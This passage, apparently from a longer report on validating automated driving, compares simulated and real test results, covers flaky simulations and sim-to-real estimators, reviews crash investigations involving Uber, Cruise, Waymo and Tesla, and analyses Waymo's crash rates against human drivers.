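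The samples are small. If the lidar system were equally likely to fail on the track and in simulation, all four failures would still fall among the real runs about 4% of the time. The corresponding chance for the camera system on the hard course is 0.4%, so that result is less likely to be due to luck. The tests with virtual obstacles matched the real failure counts on every course, which isn't very surprising because everything else in them was real. The team says its simulator's simple graphics may have widened the gap. It expects full-size cars and better simulators to have similar problems, though to a different degree.

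Because the obstacles didn't move, the experiment couldn't measure how other road users behave. Researchers usually check simulated traffic by comparing its speeds, gaps and paths with those in recordings of real traffic. But a good match doesn't show how people would respond when an automated car behaves unusually. Finding that out requires putting the car among real people.

### When one simulated test gives two verdicts

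The lidar system passed the hard course in half of its real runs, although the course stayed the same. Simulated tests can also vary from run to run, even with identical starting conditions. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between repeated runs in CARLA. Osikowicz and colleagues later found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA might be affected, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

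Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes the problem to physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency, in which parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order. A difference of a few milliseconds can determine whether a simulated car stops in time to avoid a collision.

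One response to flaky tests is to discard them, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% of its tests that gave inconsistent results. However, a test's result is most likely to change between runs when the car only just avoids a crash, so discarding these tests may remove some of the most informative ones. It is better to repeat them and report how often the car fails. If a car crashes in 20% of the runs of a test, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while five runs have a 33% chance.

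Another approach is to use two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests that give the same result in both, since those results should be more reliable. This helps with random variation, but both simulators can have the same error, such as an idealized lidar model.

Repeating a test doesn't remove the simulator's own errors. On the hard course, the simulated lidar system passed all eight runs. The simulated results were more consistent than those from the real track, but they were inaccurate.

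### Do simulated crashes resemble real ones?

Paired tests compare outcomes in scenarios that somebody has already chosen. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, examines which scenarios are chosen by comparing 1,049 simulated crashes with 282 real ones. The real set contains no near-crashes and comes from reports that companies filed with the California DMV. The team kept only crashes in which the automated system was driving. The simulated crashes come from DeepScenario, a public dataset whose creators searched for dangerous situations for Apollo, an automated driving system, on a simulated map of San Francisco.

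The team described each crash by its weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. They then measured realism in two ways. One was to compare how common each value is in the two sets:

| Characteristic | Real crashes | Simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Fog or poor visibility | 1.1% | None |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Unusual road condition, such as road work | 3.2% | None |
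| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The other measure was the distance between individual crashes. The team turned each crash into a list of 32 0s and 1s, with a single 1 for each of the five attributes. In these lists, two crashes that differ in m attributes are √(2m) apart, because each difference changes two entries. The team compressed the lists into fewer dimensions before calculating the distances. One of its criteria counts a simulated crash as similar to the real ones if it is closer to some real crash than the most isolated real crash is to its own nearest neighbor.

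The mix of crash types differed greatly between simulation and the road, but the simulated crashes were similar to real ones by distance. Both can be true because distance doesn't depend on how common each type is, so a thousand copies of one real crash would all have a distance of zero. A small distance is also easy to get with only five broad attributes. The attributes leave out speed, and "rear-end collision" covers both an automated car that hit the vehicle ahead and one that another driver hit from behind.

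The absence of fog and road work is more serious than the excess of rain, because importance sampling can correct only for the excess. DeepScenario's lead author told Song and colleagues that the simulator couldn't produce snow, construction or holes in the road. Its physics was also faulty, so a vehicle could fly into the air after a collision.

The DMV reports are also an imperfect standard. Only 5% of the real crashes happened in rain, although San Francisco had rain or other precipitation on 19% of days in 2023. Automated cars may be safer in the rain, or companies may have tested them less on wet days. The reports don't include enough information about when and where the cars drove to test either explanation.

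### Rebuilding real scenes

Developers can make scenarios more realistic by rebuilding them from recordings, but most public driving data comes from instrumented fleets in a handful of cities. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary dashcam videos instead. It focuses on road work because road work still causes problems for commercial automated cars.

A video from a single camera doesn't show how large a scene is, since a small cone nearby can look the same as a big one farther away. The team therefore matches each video with Google Street View pictures taken from known positions, which gives the scene's scale and location. Software then finds the vehicles, cones and barriers, works out their 3D positions and places them on a public map. When checked against a precisely measured dataset, the typical error in the camera car's path was within 10 centimeters, although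 a whole scene could be 3 to 9 meters off on the map.

This produced 4,244 scenes from 17 American cities. To find the scenes good enough for testing, the team replayed the human driver's path in each one and scored it like an automated car's. The drivers in the videos had driven without incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. The path scored above 90 out of 100 in 2,201 scenes, which became the benchmark.

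This automatic check is sensible, but it may reject some accurate scenes. Human drivers' paths score only 85 in a set of difficult nuPlan recordings. An accurate reconstruction could fail where cones lead traffic off the mapped road, so the benchmark may lack some of the strangest work zones.

The team then tested five planners trained on a million nuPlan scenarios, without retraining them on road work. With reactive traffic, the three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 40 out of 100, a rule-based planner scored 54, and a hybrid of learning and rules scored 60. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. The scoring permitted only the lanes along the human driver's route, and in tests without reactive traffic, the hybrid planner left those lanes in 17.8% of scenes. When the scoring permitted every mapped lane, the figure fell to 1.2%, so the planner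 had mostly strayed into mapped lanes that the human driver hadn't used.

These results concern the choice of scenarios. The planners received the exact position of every object, so the realism of simulated sensor data didn't affect the scores. The simulated drivers that reacted to traffic followed a simple formula. Nobody drove a real car with these planners through the same work zones, so the scores don't show how often the car would fail there.

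### A faithful simulator and the right scenarios

A simulator can contain the right scenario and still produce the wrong outcome. The small car's simulator had every obstacle of the hard course in the right place, but the simulated lidar performed too well to reveal the fault, so adding more scenarios would not have fixed the problem.

A simulator can also model everything it contains accurately but lack an important scenario. nuPlan's scenes come from recordings of real traffic, yet training on a million of them didn't prepare the planners for road work. More accurate lidar or tire physics wouldn't have helped, because the planners needed examples of cones that close a lane. Li and colleagues warn that simulators can match overall traffic statistics well and still miss the types of collision that kill people.

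Unrealistic simulation and missing scenarios require different tests. A paired test can expose an unrealistic simulated sensor, but it can't show that a scenario is missing, because somebody has to choose the scenario before running it in both places. Comparing a simulator's scenarios with crash reports or dashcam videos can reveal missing ones, though it doesn't test whether the simulated car behaves like the real one. United Nations guidelines on validation recommend checking that simulated and real tests agree, but a developer who reports only that agreement hasn't shown whether the simulator is missing scenarios.

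### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator doesn't have to be perfect to reduce the amount of real testing. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, collect pairs of results, each from a real drive and a simulation of the same drive, and add many results from simulation alone. Their estimate of real performance is:

average real result − β × (average simulated result in the paired drives) + β × (average simulated result in the extra drives)

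In an invented example, a car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 8 meters in 100 real drives and 9 meters in simulations of the same drives. In 10,000 further simulations, it averages 9.5 meters. With β = 1, the estimate is 8 − 9 + 9.5, or 8.5 meters. The simulator adds about a meter to the distance in the paired drives, and the higher average in the further simulations suggests that the 100 real drives were slightly more crowded than usual.

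A constant error in the simulator therefore does no harm. What matters is the correlation ρ between simulated and real results, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With n pairs, k extra simulations and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

(variance of a single real result ÷ n) × [1 − ρ²k/(n + k)]

Even with unlimited simulation, 100 paired drives can be worth only so much:

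| Correlation | Equivalent number of real drives without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,025 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 101 |

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, tried the method on real driving at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real values for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995, much higher than with the small car's simulator. An estimate from 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 extra simulations was as precise as one from 807 real drives. However, the simulations were of drives that the same driving policy had already made. An updated policy might leave the recorded path, which could lower the correlation.

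The method barely reduced the amount of real testing needed when the team used it to measure how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation was only 0.07, so 200 pairs with 400 extra simulations gave an estimate about as precise as 201 real tests would. When the correlation is this weak, the best β is close to zero, and the method gives the simulated results almost no weight. The estimate remains sound. Pooling the simulated and real results would be worse, because a large number of simulations would pull the estimate toward the simulator's error.

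The team raised the weak correlation to 0.62 by training a model to predict the robot's real result from the simulated result and the speed command. But training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the final variance was only 6% lower than with the real tests alone.

These methods also need real tests that represent the conditions of interest. If a developer ran real tests only on easy roads, the correction from those roads could be wrong elsewhere. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which uses a related method, selects the environments for real trials at random. These methods cannot account for a situation missing from both the real tests and the simulations.

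Luo and colleagues designed the method to estimate averages rather than rare extremes. Suppose a developer used it to estimate a crash rate, crashes were equally common in simulation and on the road, and the simulator reproduced half of the real ones. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes would be about 0.5, which would reduce the real driving needed by at most a quarter. The 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for estimating a death rate to within 20% would become at least 6.6 billion. The developer also couldn't measure this correlation until some of the real drives had ended in a crash.

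## What crash and incident investigations found

A crash or a traffic violation may reveal a situation that nobody thought to test. To learn whether a gap in training or simulation was responsible, an investigator has to work out what the car detected, what it predicted would happen next and why it responded as it did.

In the United States, most of the public evidence comes from two federal bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. The company writes the recall report, so the stated cause is the company's own account.

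### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system and an Uber employee at the wheel to supervise it. In its 2019 report, the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

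The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left enough time to stop. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system predicted a collision. But Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, in case of a false alarm, so the car started to slow down only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

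The supervisor had been looking at her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its test drivers as contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the encounter 20 times with that braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 runs and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

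Before it returned to public roads, Uber removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's own braking on and put two employees in each car.

The NTSB's findings suggest that the gap in coverage was in the software's design. More recordings of jaywalkers wouldn't have shortened the delay, and they would have helped little while the software had no way to treat jaywalkers as pedestrians. An attentive supervisor might have prevented the crash, but these faults might then have gone unnoticed.

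### San Francisco, 2023: after the first impact

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still ran over her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

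Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause. According to their January 2024 report, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move out of traffic. One of its cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't recognize that she was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

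Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5, too low for Cruise to have relied on road testing to find the problem first.

The stated cause is a fault in collision detection. A detector trained on few or no examples of people trapped under a car might well make this mistake, but so might a badly designed detector trained on many. A gap in the training data is therefore possible, but the inquiry did not establish one.

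Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. When Cruise staff met regulators, they tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but connection problems interrupted some of the showings. Nobody described the dragging aloud. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Under a consent order of September 2024, Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to a plan for improving its crash reporting and to send the agency extra reports for at least two years. In November 2024, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

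### Phoenix, 2023: one pickup, two collisions

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward, angled across a traffic lane and the center turn lane, when a driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, but nobody was hurt in either crash.

Waymo said in February 2024 that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup wasn't facing the way the two vehicles were moving. The company began installing a fix on December 20, finished on January 12 and then recalled the old software, which had been on 444 cars.

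This case fits a coverage gap in training better than the others do. Pickups and tow trucks are common, but this arrangement of them is rare. A policy trained almost entirely on vehicles moving in the direction they face would probably learn to predict that motion. Two cars with the same software made the same mistake within minutes, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But Waymo didn't publish how many towed vehicles its training data contained, and a hand-written rule that vehicles travel roughly the way they point would have caused the same error.

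### School buses: the fault that Waymo found

NHTSA began investigating Waymo's handling of school buses after a media report of an encounter in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and initially stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. That could explain why the car set off, because the stop arm is on the left side of the bus, but not why it kept going after it reached that side.

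Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other incidents. The Austin school district (Austin ISD) was already recording them, and in a November 20 letter it reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

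Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10. The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On August 20 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. The first event Waymo traced to this fault also happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the arm was still out.

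In this account, the cars stopped for school buses and then left for the wrong reason. A training set without school buses wouldn't explain that, because a policy that had never learned about them would have had no reason to stop. An improvement in one part of the software had interfered with an existing feature, which is close to what Henry Liu calls the seesaw problem.

A gap in testing is more plausible. Whatever checks Waymo ran before the release missed the fault, and its engineers identified it only in October, after noticing that the cars were passing school buses more often. Perhaps the tests had too few scenes in which a car waits beside a bus for a long time. The simulated traffic may also have behaved in a way that never led the software to classify the car as an obstruction, which would be a sim-to-real gap. The recall report doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell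 whether either explanation is right.

Between November 5 and November 17, Waymo installed the fix, which stopped its cars from prioritizing keeping clear of other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

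The Austin school district complained that five of the 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said it had updated the software. But all 19 happened by November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo was still installing the update then, so the cars in those five violations may not have had it yet.

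Waymo knew of 12 citations that it could link to the fault, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Waymo may not have received or analyzed a citation for every violation, but some of the others could have had a different cause, which the fix would not have addressed.

### School buses: what happened after the fix

Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have excluded school travel times from the cars' operational design domain. Waymo disagreed. School Transportation News reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, which Waymo used to test two of its cars. The session lasted four hours and, like a simulation, included only the situations that people set up. A district official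 said that the cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards, according to a document held by the Oregon Legislature.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the best-documented incident after the fix, which took place on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a message asking a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

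The car stopped correctly and requested help, but a human gave it the wrong answer. Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past two extended stop arms. More training data might have enabled the car to decide without human help, so a lack of examples could have contributed, but the NTSB's account does not establish this. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on March 25 described in Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

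On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was on every affected car, and that the agency will look for their causes. NHTSA kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

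Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the problem continued, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty release was on most of the cars for about two months before the fix, and there were roughly nine months of school between the fix and the query. If a fleet of constant size passed buses at a quarter of its earlier rate after the fix, slightly more than half of the incidents in those two periods would still come after it. Waymo's reply is also limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of the time since March and a car usually gets a citation only where a camera or a police officer catches it.

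The evidence suggests that the incidents before the fix were caused by an interaction between two parts of the software that testing failed to catch. Investigators have not determined what caused the incidents after it.

### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway road work. In Phoenix, one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from the next one. Because 12 of the 13 events fell on two days, a calculation that treated each mile as independent would be badly wrong here.

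Waymo said the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first failure could come from a coverage gap like the one Ghosh and colleagues found when they tested planners on road work. The second is a fault in how the software weighs hazards, and it can occur even when the software recognizes the construction zone. Waymo didn't say how many of the events involved each failure.

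Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events and began installing new software on June 16. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when the system detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures, so the fleet depends less on cars recognizing closures when they reach them. Freeway service began to resume on June 25. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

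The problem recurred in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were driving to hold back freeway traffic, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions, then stopped freeway service nationwide. To return to California's freeways, it must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles,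 according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

On November 19, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no software fix yet, so the interim remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways.

By then, closed lanes had become a known unsafe scenario. Waymo had at least 13 recordings of the failure, had changed its software, and had judged the cars ready to return. Some of the new incidents may have involved arrangements of cones and signs that the first fix didn't cover, and others may have happened because other hazards were given priority. No published document gives a cause for any individual incident.

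Waymo filed a second recall that day, for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions but then briefly lost sight of the officer. The car had evidently recognized the signal, so it may have failed to retain the instruction once the officer was out of view. A test that keeps the officer in view throughout would not reveal this problem.

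An earlier recall shows more clearly that a car can recognize a danger and still respond badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, as with the freeways. It kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on the software.

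### A blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm its decision first. So many cars asked at once that the assistants fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

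A small excess of questions over what assistants can answer can stop many cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 cars each send a question after every ten minutes of driving, and 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question. The cars send 50 questions a minute, but the assistants can answer only 40, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue stops growing once about 100 cars are stopped and the other 400 are sending 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, when each car sends questions a tenth as often, there would be almost no queue.

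Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively, and it revised its emergency procedures. The cars could handle an individual dark signal at an intersection. The missing scenario was hundreds of cars needing help at the same time, which a simulator that tests one car at a time cannot produce.

### A child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for that place and time, including whether it kept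 to the speed limit.

Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison is relevant to how quickly the car reacted. But if the modeled driver approaches at the same speed, it doesn't answer NHTSA's question, because a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a row of double-parked vehicles outside a school. A car going only slightly slower, at √(17² − 6²) or about 16 mph, would have stopped in the same distance with equally hard braking.

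NHTSA hasn't published a finding. A child running out from behind a parked vehicle is a standard test of automated braking, so Waymo's training probably included it. If NHTSA finds a fault, it may concern how much the car should slow down before a hazard appears, which depends on the system's objective as well as its training data.

### Driver assistance in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver assistance system. The agency had identified four crashes in which a car with the system switched on entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. NHTSA set out to examine how well the system detects and responds to poor visibility. The document that opened the investigation makes no finding about what caused the crashes.

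Tesla relies on cameras, so there are at least two possible faults. The training data may have contained too few scenes with glare, which more data could fix. Or the image may have contained too little information for any driving software to detect the hazard. In that case, the car needs another sensor or a way to detect poor visibility and slow down.

Human supervision makes the cause of a crash harder to identify. If the software makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes in fog and drivers correct 99% of them, there will be ten crashes. Much better software that makes only 100 mistakes will also lead to ten crashes if its drivers, having learned to trust it, correct only 90%. Crash reports alone can't distinguish these two cases. Glare and fog also make it harder for drivers to see, so they are most likely to miss a mistake in the same conditions that cause the software to make one.

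In the Tempe crash, investigators also had to separate the software's mistakes from the human supervisor's, although Uber's car had an automated driving system under test. The NTSB could do this because it had the car's internal data and a video of the supervisor. Investigators who have only a short crash report may know that the system was on, but not what it detected or whether the driver was watching.

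### Do rare situations explain these failures?

Developers often attribute failures to situations too rare to collect in quantity. In these cases, the explanation fits some much better than others:

| Situation | Common for human drivers? | Fault described so far | Was the situation missing from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | Yes | Design, delayed braking and human supervision | Missing from the design; training data unknown |
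| Person thrown under the car | Almost never | Collision detection | Possibly |
| Pickup towed backward at an angle | Rarely | Prediction | Probably, or very scarce |
| Stopped school bus, before the fix | Yes | Prediction combined with a rule about yielding | Unlikely |
| Stopped school bus, after the fix | Yes | A remote assistant's error in one incident | No verdict |
| Closed freeway lane | Yes | Recognition, priorities or both | Possibly in part |
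| Dark signals across a city | Rarely | Too few remote assistants for the demand | Unlikely |
| Child running out near a school | Sometimes | No finding | No verdict |
| Glare, fog or dust | Yes | No finding | No verdict |

School buses and road work are common. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes recent incidents as situations that human drivers commonly encounter. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, the rate assumed in the earlier example of an exposure model, a fleet that drives two million miles a week meets 2,000 of them a week, so Waymo had plenty of buses to record.

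Rarity could reasonably explain the first violations, because familiar objects can appear in unusual arrangements. Buses and stop signs are common, but a bus that the software classifies the car as blocking, or a stop sign held by a worker, is less so. However, almost any failure looks rare if it is described in enough detail afterwards, so the explanation needs to make a prediction. If rarity were the whole problem, the failures should become much less common once the developer had found them, collected examples and retrained the software.

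As far as anyone outside Waymo can tell, the towed pickup collision fits that prediction, because the company hasn't reported another like it. The closed freeway lanes don't fit, because at least 11 incidents followed the June update. The evidence on school buses is mixed, since violations continued after the fix, but Waymo says the citations stopped in March. In cases like these, fixing the behavior and checking that the fix works in every variation of the situation seems harder than finding the situation.

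### What a case report leaves out

Nobody has shown that a coverage gap in training data caused any of these failures. Where a gap is a plausible cause, it is inferred from how the car behaved. Investigators would need access to the training data to confirm it, but companies rarely publish what those data contain, and none of the public documents on these cases describes a search of them.

Waymo's recall reports on failures involving school buses, flooding and construction zones are brief. All three leave the field for the cause on NHTSA's form blank, although the description of the defect usually includes part of the cause. The reports also omit which simulated tests the software passed before the cars failed.

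In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo containing 12 requests, NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, how the system detects and classifies them, and what had led to each wrong decision. It also asked for every related test and simulation, including planned ones. Waymo's answers could show whether its simulator included a car waiting beside a bus and concluding that it was in the way. But NHTSA did not ask directly what was in the training data, so even a complete answer might not show whether a situation was missing from that data or was included but the policy failed to learn it.

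Case reports are also a biased sample of failures. Austin's violations came to light because the district's buses have cameras, and the freeway incidents happened near road crews and police. An equally dangerous mistake on an empty street is recorded only in the company's logs, and the company will find it only if it knows what to look for.

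## What the records of deployed fleets show

Investigations start from failures that somebody noticed. A fleet's record also includes the miles on which nothing went wrong, so it can show how often the cars crash. Waymo has by far the most complete public record of any driverless fleet.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

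| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent and the human figures were exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

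Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo's summary, they found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, 82% fewer with motorcyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The percentages have hardly changed since, although the fleet has driven nearly five times as far.

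### How the comparison works

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. The crash rate for human drivers comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights each part of a city in the human rate by its share of the fleet's mileage.

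NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the true human rate should be about 1.47 times the recorded one (1 ÷ 0.68). Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes. Without it, the human figure would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting of airbag deployments or serious injuries, though people probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

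A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each robotaxi that crashes, so it should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. For every million miles driven in the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Compared with the crash rate of 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would seem more than 70% worse.

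### Independent analyses

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, adjusted for unreported crashes by removing automated cars' minor crashes instead of raising the figure for human drivers. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

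Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%), based on 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven crashes, it was unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries, the injury crash rate would still be 72% below the rate for human drivers.

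Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so the team checked for signs that police had become involved. They found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. The analysis isn't fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also written guidelines with Waymo employees for such comparisons.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This comparison can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often, but it can include every company that files reports. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts of crashes. Depending on the definitions used, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle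 was 19% to 56% as large. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. These differences are consistent with Waymo's figures, which show especially large reductions in crashes at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

### Disputes over the comparison

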